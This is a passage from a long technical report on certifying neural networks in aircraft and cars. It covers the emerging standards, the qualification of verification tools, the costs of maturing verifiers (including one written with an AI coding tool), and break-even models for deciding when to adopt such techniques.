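Neither that presentation nor Bezzecchi and colleagues' account lists formal proof among the activities the draft requires. The draft sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them, so a project could presumably offer a proof that its trained model meets a requirement.

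The publication date has been delayed repeatedly. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year. By August the target was June 2026, with about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot still to work through. EUROCAE (2026) then gave the third quarter, and the committee's page, *WG-114*, now lists 31 December 2026. It lists the supporting information and example uses for June 2027, so early users may have to interpret the text without them.

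The standard will not be binding when it is published, and following it may not be enough unless EASA and the FAA recognise it. EASA worries that it will arrive too late to support the agency's rules. The FAA thinks it focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles rather than detailed rules for approving AI. The agency wants to use existing procedures wherever they work and to begin with low-criticality functions. It also separates "learned" AI, whose weights are fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. NASA's engineers had already found they needed this distinction on the F-15. The FAA's first approvals will cover only learned AI.

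When existing procedures do not fit, the FAA and the applicant use an issue paper to record how that particular project will show that it complies. Collins Aerospace did this for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower conventional calculation. Collins chose the network partly because it is at level D, where a bad recommendation does little harm. The company described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper on how such evidence could meet the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no formal proof in that evidence. Cofer works for Collins, so the account comes from the applicant's side.

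In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed characteristics it expects applicants to turn into requirements. They include the network's expected error, the confidence in its output, its behaviour outside its intended conditions, and its sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input changes slightly). A verifier can bound sensitivity over a whole region of inputs, whereas a test measures it at single points. If the FAA keeps its emphasis on the finished network, verification results may be easier to use as evidence with the FAA than under a standard that focuses on process.

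### Road vehicles

Car makers work with two older standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough. A detector that misses a pedestrian at dusk usually falls under ISO 21448.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends two road-vehicle safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, to AI. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, control of the datasets, analysis of the component's errors, verification and validation, and monitoring after release. The project uses the results in a safety argument, where it must explain why the techniques it chose, which may include formal proof, are adequate for the product. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is faster for ISO to publish than a full standard, and ISO must review it within three years. Car makers don't have to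 follow ISO/PAS 8800, although a customer can require it in a contract.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of ordinary software for the two highest of its four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), C and D, but does not "highly recommend" it for any level. The standard has no equivalent entry for learned weights.

### Robustness standards and the AI Act

ISO/IEC 24029 is the only standard in the table devoted to the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, classifies methods as statistical, formal or empirical. Part 2 explains how to use formal methods. A team states the region of inputs and the property, picks a method such as a solver or abstract interpretation, and reports what it established. The properties include stability, which is close to local robustness, and reachability. The standard does not specify how large ε should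 be or what share of inputs must pass, so two companies could both follow it and end up with guarantees of very different strength. ISO/IEC also has a draft specification on verification and validation of AI systems, covering formal methods, simulation and evaluation.

The EU AI Act is law, but its wording is looser than any of these. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to maintain it throughout their life. Suppliers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans, which puts the Act closer to runtime assurance than to proof. They must also be protected against adversarial inputs, where appropriate. The Commission is expected to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods, so legislators evidently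 did not think satisfactory ones existed.

The Act came into force in August 2024, with duties starting in stages. The duties for high-risk systems were to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

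Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to aircraft and cars only indirectly. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes rules under existing aviation and vehicle laws, which is why EASA is writing its own rules.

### Tool qualification

These documents all concern evidence about the network, but if a tool produces part of that evidence, an authority will also want to know why it should trust the tool. DO-178C requires tool qualification when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody checks its output in the usual way. EASA applies the same principle to tools that use AI. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output unchecked, the evidence for the tool should match the risk.

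DO-330, the companion standard for tools, has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. The strictest levels are for tools that could put an error into the product, such as a program that converts a trained network into flight code. Unless engineers check the code it produces, that program needs TQL-1 for level A software, TQL-2 for B, TQL-3 for C and TQL-4 for D.

A verifier can fail to detect an error in the product, but it cannot introduce one. If its output replaces only the check it automates, it needs TQL-5 at every software level. If the team also uses the result to drop another check or leave out a protective feature, the verifier needs TQL-4 for software at levels A and B, and TQL-5 at levels C and D.

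ISO 26262 reaches a similar result with a tool confidence level, based on whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or hide one, and how likely the project is to notice by other means. The levels run from 1, which requires no qualification, to 3. At levels 2 and 3, a team can point to a record of successful use, assess the tool's development process, validate the tool, or use a tool developed to a safety standard. For the most critical functions, the standard recommends the last two over the others. This makes sense for a verifier, because its mistakes can stay hidden through years of apparently successful use.

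### One verifier in two jobs

A team with a level C network might plan several hundred robustness tests and, at first, use a verifier only to look for faults. It reruns every counterexample on the product's own code and still carries out all the planned tests, so if the verifier misses a fault, the team is no worse off than it would have been without the tool. The team can therefore use a version that a university group released last week without a manual, and it doesn't have to give the authority any evidence about the tool.

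Suppose a team wants to cancel its robustness tests because a verifier has proved the property. A false proof could leave a fault undetected, so the verifier must be qualified to TQL-5. The team has to write down what it needs from the tool, including the file format, layer types and kinds of property it must handle and the computer it will run on. It agrees a qualification plan with the authority, tests the tool against those needs, fixes the version, and keeps a record of known problems. Benchmarks with planted counterexamples would be an obvious choice for the tests. TQL-5 does not require the developers' internal documents, so a team can in principle qualify a research tool without their help. But the team must review the evidence again whenever it adopts a new version of the verifier or of the GPU library the verifier uses.

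| Use of the verifier | Aviation | Road vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for faults; all planned tests go ahead | No qualification | Usually confidence level 1, no qualification |
| Proof replaces the robustness tests | TQL-5 | Up to confidence level 3, less if other checks would catch a false proof |
| Proof also justifies removing a runtime check on the output | TQL-5 at levels C and D, TQL-4 at A and B | As above, with one check fewer to catch a false proof |

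The step from TQL-5 to TQL-4 is bigger than it looks, because TQL-4 calls for the tool's own requirements, development plans, and tests that cover those requirements. Producing these usually means involving the developers. Research groups seldom keep such records, and writing them afterwards costs money. TQL-3 and stricter levels also require measuring how much of the tool's code its tests run. As long as regulators limit networks to levels C and D, which excludes the most valuable uses, a verifier should never need more than TQL-5, so its qualification should stay fairly light.

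Even if the tool is qualified, its proof may not be good evidence. For ordinary software, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows formal analysis to replace some tests, but the team must justify that the method is sound and that its assumptions hold. The assumptions would be hard to justify if the verifier used real-number arithmetic and the network ran in 32-bit floating point, and the wrong answers in the 2026 competition would raise doubts about the tool. If the verifier produced proofs that a small checker could confirm, the team could qualify the checker instead of the verifier.

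No company or research group appears to have announced that it qualified a neural network verifier under either standard. One could have done so privately, since an aviation project qualifies a tool for its own use and need not publish anything. For ordinary software, Jean Souyris and colleagues described in 2009 how Airbus had used Caveat, a tool that proves properties of C code, in place of unit tests for some of the A380's software. No neural network verifier has a comparable public record, which it would need to justify a level 9 rating on NASA's readiness scale.

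### Are the standards too late?

Many in industry think the lack of an agreed standard holds back adoption. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the authorities do not agree on one process, companies will have to certify twice, at a cost that would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They work for three manufacturers that would bear that cost, but the uncertainty is real. A manager planning equipment for 2030 cannot find out today whether a formal proof will be accepted as evidence, while testing will be accepted under all of these documents. The safe choice is therefore to spend the verification budget on tests, so the lack of a standard probably holds back formal proof more than other techniques.

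The argument for waiting is that a standard can keep a bad method in use for a long time. DO-178B came out in 1992 and its successor in 2011. If the joint committee had been in a hurry when it first met in 2019, it could easily have required neuron coverage, which then looked like the natural replacement for code coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues published their evidence against neuron coverage the following year, and by then projects might have been obliged to measure it even though it is a poor guide to how many faults their tests find. EASA also wants the standard to reflect experience from several real uses, and in 2019 there was hardly any.

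Both sides are right, but about software at different levels. At levels C and D, the Collins case suggests that an authority and a company can already agree on what evidence is enough, so the main thing missing is the published standard, ED-324. At levels A and B, no technique has yet shown that a network of useful size meets the required failure rates, and publishing ED-324 in December would not change that.

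The Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties largely because the supporting standards were not ready. The postponement in turn delays better standards, because companies are under somewhat less pressure to produce the evidence those standards could draw on. The FAA's issue papers partly avoid this problem, since they allow approvals before a standard exists. But the FAA does not normally publish them, so the next company may have to work out much of the same agreement again.

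## What does it cost to bring a technique to usable readiness?

The maturation cost of a technique is the one-off cost of taking it from research prototype to something a project team can use and defend. It includes training engineers, extending the tool to the project's own network, negotiating an issue paper with the FAA and perhaps qualifying the tool. The verifier's developers never see these costs, and research papers rarely mention them. Other costs recur every time the team checks a network.

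| Kind | Cost | How often it arises |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | Adding the network's layer types and file format to the tool | Once per architecture |
| One-off | Writing a manual, fixing bugs, testing releases | Once, then upkeep for as long as anyone uses the tool |
| One-off | Training | Once per engineer |
| One-off | Qualification | Once per project, with a review for each new version |
| Each use | Writing properties | For each requirement, with revisions when the inputs change |
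| Each use | Computing the proofs | Whenever the network changes |
| Each use | Reading the results and dealing with "unknown" | Whenever the network changes |

A project that checks n versions of a network pays M + nu, where M is the cost of maturing the technique and u is the cost of checking one version.

Developers can often reduce the work each use of a technique takes (u) by putting more work into developing it first (M). NASA's researchers, for example, wrote a converter to replace the kind of hand translation that had taken 1.5 work-months for Remote Agent.

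A project's costs also depend on who pays for development. If a university group adds a layer type to a public verifier, every later user gets it free. A company that adds it to a private copy pays for all the work, and may have to redo it when the public version is updated.

### Published figures for neural network verifiers

No developer of a neural network verifier appears to have published the full cost of making one ready for use. The available figures cover only parts of the work.

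Stony Brook University's *Enhanced Testing of Autonomous Systems using Formal Methods (Year 2)* records a $123,615 grant from the US Air Force's research office for the year to July 2022. The grant went to Stanley Bak, who, with Tran, found the ACAS Xu collisions. At an American university, that amount probably pays for one doctoral student and a small part of a professor's time.

Larger programmes are even less informative about cost. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge support from the US Air Force, the National Science Foundation, DARPA and the German Research Foundation, but give no amounts. Knowing the amounts would not help much, because such grants pay for research and tool-building together.

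The US Navy is paying Charles River Analytics to make existing verification algorithms usable by non-experts, work that university groups tend to skip. *TOOL-VAN* describes the resulting toolbox. The company studied how defence analysts would use such a tool, then built a drag-and-drop interface. The software chooses a suitable method and produces a report predicting how the network will behave under different lighting, contrast or weather. The company says that Phase I showed the idea was feasible, and that Phase II will add more formal methods and improve the interface.

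Charles River Analytics does not give the contract's price. Its two phases match those of the US government's small-business research contracts, which normally allow up to about $300,000 for Phase I and $2 million for Phase II. If this contract is one of them, making existing verifiers usable by non-experts costs up to a couple of million dollars. That amount would not cover inventing the algorithms, and probably not qualification either.

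A research group at Vanderbilt University did the same kind of work to produce n2v. The group's older verifier, NNV, runs in MATLAB, a commercial package that many machine learning teams do not use. To make adoption easier, the group rewrote the tool in Python and connected it directly to PyTorch, a widely used training library. Users of n2v do not need a MATLAB licence, but in the 2026 competition n2v proved over a third fewer properties than NNV.

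### Licences and computing

Several other competition tools also depend on paid software or restrict free use. alpha-beta-CROWN needs Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, for some benchmarks, and NeuralSAT and Bright list it too. Universities get Gurobi free, so a research group may not notice a cost that a company would have to budget for. CORA needs MATLAB. PyRAT is free only for academic research, so a company would have to agree terms with CEA.

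The competition's organisers, Ladner and colleagues, write that running every submission on Amazon's machines is expensive now that more teams enter more benchmarks. They published their evaluation platform so that teams can test tools on their own servers first. Two sponsors, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing in 2026.

Computing costs are small for a single project. Amazon's list price for the GPU machine is about $2.50 an hour. A tool that used up every time limit in the main track would run for 132 hours and cost about $330. The 186 ACAS Xu instances would cost at most $15, the same as nine minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

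Networks that are harder to verify cost more. At the same hourly rate, the 2,994 timeouts in Kaulen's experiments with certified training would cost about $2,000, which is still less than a week of an engineer's time. A team that retrained all six networks would have to pay that again.

### The labour in each use

Most of the cost of each use is therefore people's time, and an example from conventional software shows how that time is spent. Brat's *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems* describes how NASA checked the guidance software in a model of a transport aircraft against 20 requirements that engineers had adapted from those for the Boeing 737. The tools verified ten requirements directly and one through a mixture of limited model checking and testing. Three described behaviour that the model did not include.

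Engineers had to break the other six requirements into parts. One required the guidance system to climb at a set rate, within the limits of engine performance and airspeed. Engineers replaced it with four smaller requirements and wrote two assumptions by hand, including that the sensor signals are correct. Brat does not say how long this took, but it is skilled work, and someone has to review the assumptions as carefully as the proof.

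According to Brat, many languages exist for writing formal requirements, but industry uses none of them in practice because the notation is either too mathematical or not expressive enough. With neural networks, the verifier must also be connected to the rest of the system. Daggitt (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, says that deploying verifiers has been harder than researchers expected, because there are many components and verifiers are difficult to combine with other reasoning tools.

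### The seL4 kernel

Conventional formal methods have better records of total effort. The best-known figures come from seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs may do). Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that designing and writing it took about 2.2 person-years, and that proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took about 20 person-years.

About nine of the 20 person-years went into proof tools, libraries and automation that later projects could reuse, which is close to the effort of maturing the technique. The other 11 went into the proof for this particular kernel, or roughly two working hours per line of C. The team expected a second kernel to need only about six person-years, because the tools existed and the team had learned how to use them. That forecast may be optimistic, because the team wanted others to adopt the method.

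The seL4 figures suggest that the first user of a technique has to do much more work than that use alone requires. If the tools, which took nine person-years to develop, had been used for only one kernel, they would have nearly doubled the effort needed for its proof.

### Astrée at Airbus

Astrée is an analyser that proves C programs free of run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array. It is based on abstract interpretation, the theory also used in zonotope verifiers. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published that theory in 1977.

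The Cousots and their colleagues in Paris began building Astrée in 2001. In 2003 they used it to analyse the main flight control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C, in under two hours. Airbus later used it for the A380, and the German company AbsInt began selling it around the end of 2009. Getting from theory to product took more than 30 years, but only the last eight or so were spent on Astrée.

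During those eight years, the developers did a lot of work to adapt the tool to the customer's software. An analyser's bounds, like a network verifier's, can be too loose, and the analyser then gives false alarms. An early version gave about 1,200 alarms on the A340 software. The developers worked through the causes and added new kinds of bound, including some designed for the digital filters common in flight control code. This cut the number to 11, and later versions removed the rest.

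In *Astrée: From Research to Industry* (2007), David Delmas and Jean Souyris of Airbus describe specialising the tool in two stages. The developers first adapt it to one class of properties and one family of programs, and the user then adjusts it for each program in the family. Delmas and Souyris concluded that the supplier and the customer have to work closely together. The cost of maturing the tool therefore includes the work of Airbus's engineers, even though no research grant paid for it.

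### Where the comparison fails

Astrée's users do not have to write a specification, because no C program should contain errors such as division by zero and the same list of errors works for every customer. Local robustness is the nearest equivalent for a neural network, but a robust network can still give wrong outputs. A company checking a network has to find and justify properties for its own product, even with a better tool.

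Adapting a network verifier to a customer's needs is also harder than adapting Astrée. A false alarm from Astrée points to a line of code that an engineer wrote for a reason, and programs in the same family tend to cause the same alarms. When a network verifier returns "unknown", the team is left with perhaps hundreds of unstable ReLUs, none of which an engineer designed.

Old verification results are less useful after a network is retrained than after software is changed. When seL4's developers change one function, much of the old proof still holds, whereas retraining can change every weight in a network. But people had to guide seL4's proof step by step, while a network verifier runs on its own once it has the property, so repeating a proof after retraining mostly takes machine time. The comparison with seL4 therefore probably overstates the labour each network proof takes and understates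 how hard it is to decide what to prove.

Conventional tools do not transfer easily to networks either. Manino and colleagues found that software verifiers gave correct verdicts on only 11 per cent of their neural network programs. NASA had a milder version of this problem with IKOS, an analyser based on the same theory as Astrée. Brat reports its results on the code of an adaptive neural network controller for the F-15. Of 292 checks for access outside the allotted memory, IKOS proved 254 safe and gave warnings on 20, and the other 18 were in code that could never run. He attributes the warnings to the large matrix that holds the network. Even without the warnings, the analysis would have shown only that the code used memory correctly, not whether the controller flew the aircraft well.

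### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

All of these costs date from before AI systems could write most of a program. In *vibe coding*, a developer describes the goal in ordinary language, a language model writes the code, and the developer accepts it with little or no review (*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, 2026). Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University describe their verifier, Vibecheck, as vibe-coded. They built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

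Vibecheck finished less than 3 per cent behind alpha-beta-CROWN in the 2026 competition and incurred no penalties for wrong answers. nnenum, an older verifier that Bak wrote and that Wehbe helped to update for 2026, came eleventh. It ran without a GPU and entered about half as many benchmarks as Vibecheck, so their results are not quite comparable.

The competition report does not say how many hours Bak and Wehbe worked, what they paid for the AI model or how they tested the code. It refers readers to a blog post by Bak for the development process. Two people working full time for two months would have put in four work-months. alpha-beta-CROWN had a team of nine this year and builds on a series of papers dating back to 2018. Writing a competitive verifier clearly takes much less work than it did, at least for these two people.

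Other researchers had already published nearly all the methods that Vibecheck combines. Its developers describe only one part as "maybe new", a fast branch-and-bound solver for GPUs. Cordeiro and colleagues counted more than a dozen existing verifiers in 2025, and the code of several is public, so Claude may well have learned from some of it.

The developers' experience also counts. According to Stony Brook University, Bak earned his doctorate in 2013 and spent several years in the Air Force Research Laboratory's verification and validation group. He is also a general chair of VNN-COMP, although other people ran the evaluation and the organisers published the result files. An engineer without this background could ask for the same program, but would find it harder to notice when a bound was wrong or a method was a dead end.

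The competition probably made the work easier. Its organisers have published benchmarks and each tool's results since 2020, so a coding tool can make a change, test it on thousands of these problems and compare the answers with those of earlier verifiers. A company with an unusual network or a new kind of property has no such collection, so its own AI-written extension may take longer and be harder to test.

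### Which costs remain

Judging by the competition, Vibecheck is at about level 5 on NASA's readiness scale, like the other leading verifiers. It reached that level much faster than they did, but the higher levels require use in real products, so writing code alone is not enough to reach them.

Bringing Vibecheck to usable readiness also requires more evidence that its proofs are correct. Its absence from the table of wrong answers is encouraging, but the competition could refute a proof only when somebody had a counterexample. alpha-beta-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 1,161, so for at least 21 false properties alpha-beta-CROWN had a counterexample and Vibecheck did not. These properties were Vibecheck's best opportunities to report a false proof, and it received no penalty on any of them. If they were a random sample of 21, the formula for failure-free tests would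 rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a false-proof rate above about 13 per cent on such properties. The true rate could be far lower, but a safety case would need more evidence.

Opus 4.8 wrote most of Vibecheck, and having it review the code as well would help only up to a point. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes formal verification of critical parts of the company's Monad blockchain, which uncovered bugs that Opus 4.8 had missed. This is a company's account of its own work and concerns a different kind of software, but Opus 4.8 might overlook similar mistakes in Vibecheck.

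A more promising way to reduce the work needed to trust a verifier is a separate proof checker, like the one Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote for Marabou. With one, a project would not need to consider who or what wrote the verifier. Vibecheck's description does not mention proof output, so its users cannot yet rely on having their results checked this way.

AI can also do much of the proving, but deciding what to prove is harder to delegate. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Tobias Philipp supervised a coding agent but wrote no code himself. The agent produced 77,700 lines of security software in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for proofs, and an automatic prover settled 49,280 proof tasks. Supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand. If the same saving applied to a kernel, seL4's 11 person-years would fall to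 between three and seven person-months. The proofs still missed several critical defects, since they can only catch violations of what somebody has specified.

*VeriBench* (2026) makes a related criticism of the benchmarks that measure AI on such tasks. Two of them, FVAPPS and DafnyBench, supply the specification, so they don't test whether the AI can formulate the right theorem. On another, CLEVER, Claude Code solves nearly every problem, but the researchers who reported this also found mistakes in benchmark specifications. A team that let an AI model write the properties for a pedestrian detector would still need someone to judge whether they were the right ones.

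Operating the tools is easier to automate. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* presents instructions and software that let coding agents choose among more than 60 verifiers for conventional programs, select a property, run the tool and explain the result. Similar software for neural network verifiers would reduce the training engineers need and the time they spend on each use. It would also make it easier to run a proof without understanding its assumptions.

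Qualification may not be a major obstacle for AI-written tools at TQL-5, which does not require the developers' internal documents. TQL-4 does require them, and a vibe-coded tool may have none. *AfterVibe* (2026) proposes extracting a specification from finished code and testing the specification by having an AI model regenerate the code from it. However, if a verifier computes a wrong bound, the extracted specification may include that bound as a requirement.

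Code that is cheap to write can even raise the cost of qualification, because developers who can rewrite half a verifier in a week will release new versions more often. A project that adopts every new version has to review its qualification evidence each time. Staying with one version avoids these reviews, but the project has to follow the bug reports for later versions and work out which of its proofs the bugs affect.

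## When does it pay to adopt a technique early, and when to wait?

A project that knows what a technique would cost still has to decide when to adopt it. The project may pay for a technique that never works if it commits too early, or finish the design before the technique is ready if it waits too long. Large engineering programmes manage this risk with readiness gates, reviews that a technology passes only if it has reached a stated readiness level.

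### Readiness gates

The most important review is the preliminary design review, where a team presents its overall design and asks for permission to work out the details. According to GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual audit of the agency's major projects, teams are supposed to complete technology development by this review. Senior managers then set the project's cost and schedule baselines. If development costs are later likely to exceed the baseline by 15 per cent, NASA must tell Congress, and above 30 per cent the project needs Congress's permission to continue.

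NASA's projects aim to have their critical technologies at readiness level 6 by the preliminary design review. GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* reports that nine of the 11 projects with such technologies in 2024 had done so, by their own assessment. GAO's 2020 guide to readiness assessments, the *TRA Guide*, is stricter. It warns that a project with technology below level 7 at this review may approve a design that will not stay stable. If a technology is late, the guide says the programme manager can use a more mature alternative, ask the user to change the requirements, or keep developing the technology.

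These gates are meant for technologies inside the product, and a verifier is not part of the aircraft. The date still matters, because by then the team has usually chosen the network's size, the sensors and the backup controller, and has begun to agree a test plan with the authority. Suppose a verifier becomes usable a year later, but only for networks with half as many unstable ReLUs as the team's. To use it, the team would have to train a different network, repeat its tests and renegotiate the plan. If the proofs were supposed to replace some of the tests, the team has probably paid for those tests anyway, since it could not risk having neither proofs nor tests. A late technique may still find faults before release, but it mostly benefits the next product.

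By the levels given earlier, held-out testing and adversarial search would pass GAO's gate at level 7. Runtime assurance would pass NASA's gate at level 6. The leading formal verifiers are at level 5 and would pass neither.

### What immature technology has cost

The best-known evidence for these gates comes from American weapons programmes. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) compared the research and development costs of 52 programmes with their first full estimates. It counted a programme as mature if all its critical technologies had worked in an operational environment (level 7) by the time development started. The Department of Defense preferred a lower standard, which required them to have worked only in a relevant environment (level 6), so GAO repeated the comparison using that standard. GAO published new figures a year later.

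| Year of report | Standard for "mature" | Share of programmes mature at start | Cost growth, mature | Cost growth, immature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Level 7 | 10% | 4.8% | 34.9% |
| 2006 | Level 6 | 23% | 18.8% | 34.6% |
| 2007 | Fully mature | 16% | 2.6% | 32.3% |

The difference between the first two rows suggests that the step from level 6 to level 7 matters a great deal. In that step, a verifier moves from a realistic imitation of a project to a real one.

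GAO also examined when the extra costs appeared in 29 programmes that had finished development or gone into production. Their development costs grew by 28.3 per cent in total. About 70 per cent of that growth came after the critical design review, roughly halfway through development, by which point changing a technology means redoing finished work.

### Why the figures do not show cause

The programmes chose their own technologies, so those with mature technologies probably differed from those with immature ones in other ways too. A programme to build a new stealth fighter needs more untried technology than one that upgrades an existing radar, and it also has more parts that can go wrong for other reasons. It could overrun even if all its technologies were mature.

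Demanding requirements could also lead projects both to use immature technology and to overrun. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) found that inflexible performance requirements sometimes pushed immature technologies into products. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) found that 63 per cent of programmes had changed their requirements after development began, which can raise costs however mature the technology is.

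The averages also depend heavily on a few programmes. The mature group in the first row contained only about five of the 52 programmes. The averages also give more weight to expensive programmes, and two of these, the Joint Strike Fighter and the Army's Future Combat Systems, made up 53 per cent of the total cost of the 26 programmes that GAO could track from the start. Both had started with immature technologies. For growth in the cost of each unit produced, GAO also gives simple averages, which show a smaller gap. They were 2.8 per cent for mature programmes and 19.8 per cent for immature ones, compared with weighted averages of under 1 per cent and nearly 27 per cent.

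An older comparison in GAO's *TRA Guide* has the same weakness, more obviously. The Comanche helicopter started with technologies at levels 3 and 5, and its costs doubled. An anti-armour weapon that started at levels 2 and 3 overran by 88 per cent. A Hughes satellite whose new solar cells were at level 6 and a Jaguar car whose new controls were at level 8 had no overruns. But a car is much easier to build than a military helicopter, and GAO adds that changes to the Comanche's scope, funding and pace also contributed.

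It is still very plausible that immature technology causes some of the overruns, because unexpected work costs money. The effect is probably smaller for verification techniques, because a team can usually fall back on testing if a verifier fails, whereas a helicopter cannot fly if its new rotor fails.

### A simple break-even model

The gates show when a technique must be ready, but not whether anyone should pay to get it ready. A small model helps with that. Let M be the maturation cost, p the chance that the technique then works well enough to use, B the benefit to each project that uses it, and c the cost of using it on one project. The company pays M whether or not the technique works. If it has n projects that could use the technique, its expected gain is

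pn(B − c) − M,

so the investment breaks even after

n = M / (p(B − c))

projects.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. If M = $2.0 million, p = 0.5, B = $1.5 million and c = $0.2 million, the expected gain per project is 0.5 × (1.5 − 0.2) = $0.65 million. The company breaks even at 2.0/0.65 ≈ 3.1 projects, so it needs at least four.

Suppose that $1.2 million of M is programming and the other $0.8 million is qualification, training and documentation. If AI coding tools remove three quarters of the programming cost, as Vibecheck's two-month development suggests they might, M falls to $1.1 million. The break-even point is then 1.7 projects, so two are enough.

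| Number of projects | Expected gain, M = 2.0 | Expected gain, M = 1.1 | Expected gain, free programming (M = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.35 | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.80 |

Even if the programming were free, the technique would not pay for itself on a single project, because the remaining $0.8 million in costs is more than one project's expected gain. With these numbers, a project manager responsible for one product should wait, while a company planning four similar products should invest.

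The chance of success matters as much as the cost. If p is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the company needs seven projects at the original M. A cheap trial can reduce the risk. Suppose the company first spends $0.2 million to find out whether the technique will work, and spends the other $1.8 million only if it will. The expected maturation cost is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = $1.1 million, the same as with the AI coding tools, so the company again needs two projects. Real trials are less conclusive, but even a rough one on the company's own network may be a better first step than writing more code.

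B is the hardest number to estimate. Brat writes that verification and validation account for 75 per cent of the cost of developing an airliner's software, and that testing catches 96 per cent of faults, although engineers introduce most of them much earlier. If he is right, a technique that finds faults sooner could save a lot of money. But his figures are for conventional software, and they come from a paper about tools for making its verification cheaper. Nobody has published comparable figures for neural networks.

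### Deadlines

The formula treats a benefit as equally valuable whenever it arrives, which is wrong if a project has a readiness gate. Suppose the technique has a 50 per cent chance of working eventually, but only a 20 per cent chance before the first project's preliminary design review. The expected gain on that project drops from $0.65 million to $0.26 million. With M at 1.1, the company needs three projects to break even instead of two.

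A team can protect itself by planning two routes to approval, one with the new technique and one with ordinary tests, and choosing between them at the review. GAO notes that agencies often develop competing technologies in parallel in the early stages for a similar reason. But the second route costs money, and for a small project that may cancel out the whole benefit of the new technique.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

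The model also leaves out the other companies that could use the technique. If four companies have one suitable project each, together they can expect to gain 4 × 0.65 = $2.6 million from a technique that costs $2.0 million to mature, so the investment is worthwhile for the industry. But a company that pays for it alone loses $1.35 million on average, while each of the others gains $0.65 million for free if the tool becomes public. Each company would therefore prefer to wait for another to pay, and if they all wait, none of them gets the technique.

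Waiting also provides information. Once one company has used a verifier on a real product, the next company knows the verifier can work and has an example to show the authority, so its own p is close to 1. Companies reduce this advantage when they keep the tool or the approval agreement private, as does the FAA by not normally publishing issue papers.

Splitting the cost would solve the problem in the example, since each company would pay $0.5 million and expect to gain $0.65 million. Competitors would find this hard to arrange, which is a good reason for governments to pay, since a public programme can count the benefit to every user rather than to a single project.

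NASA developed IKOS, an analyser for conventional software, with public money and released it as open source. *Software Engineering Research/Developer Collaborations in 2005* (Pressburger, 2006) describes another approach, in which researchers worked with NASA's development teams to apply three new software engineering technologies to three projects. The aims were to help the projects, to spread the technologies within NASA if they proved useful, and to give the researchers feedback. A project that joins such a scheme gets expert help that it would otherwise have to buy.

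However, a public programme can pay for the code and the manual but still lack the real product that the highest readiness levels require. Brat reports that NASA was unable to try IKOS on commercial flight systems and had to use its own controllers and open-source software, mainly for drones. According to Pfleeger's summary in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (1998), Marvin Zelkowitz's 1995 study of NASA found that most of the new technologies that succeeded there did so outside the channels the agency had set up for technology transfer. NASA also rarely relied on personal contact between a technology's developers and its users, which had worked well in many other organisations.

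The main shared resources for neural networks are the public verifiers and the benchmarks of the annual competition. They lower M for everyone, and a company that adds support for its own type of network to a public tool may later benefit from other users' improvements.

### Accidents

So far, B includes only what a project saves, such as through cheaper tests or fewer late corrections, but a technique might also prevent an accident. Suppose an accident would cost $500 million and the technique lowers its probability over a product's life by 0.001. That adds $0.5 million to B and lowers the break-even point from four projects to three at the original M.

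A company may count only the part of this harm that it expects to pay for. Passengers and other road users bear much of the rest, so a company can sensibly wait even when society would be better off if it adopted the technique. Regulation can correct this by requiring the evidence or by making companies pay for more of the harm.

Nobody knows how much a formal proof lowers the chance of an accident, so anyone can justify a technique by assuming a large enough reduction. The technique could even make the product more dangerous, if a team cancels its robustness tests because of a false proof.

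### Why finding bugs comes first

A team that uses a verifier only to look for counterexamples avoids most of these difficulties, because it does not have to qualify the tool and a wrong answer does little harm. Suppose, for illustration, that M is 0.2, p is 0.8, B is 0.4 and c is 0.05. The break-even point is then 0.2/(0.8 × 0.35), or about 0.7, so the team breaks even on its first project even though the benefit is much smaller than before.

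A project can adopt a verification technique later if it wants counterexamples rather than proofs. A proof that replaces tests must be in the plan before the tests begin, but a counterexample is useful until the product is released, and sometimes afterwards. Finding a counterexample also takes a less advanced tool, as SuperSimple showed in the 2026 competition.

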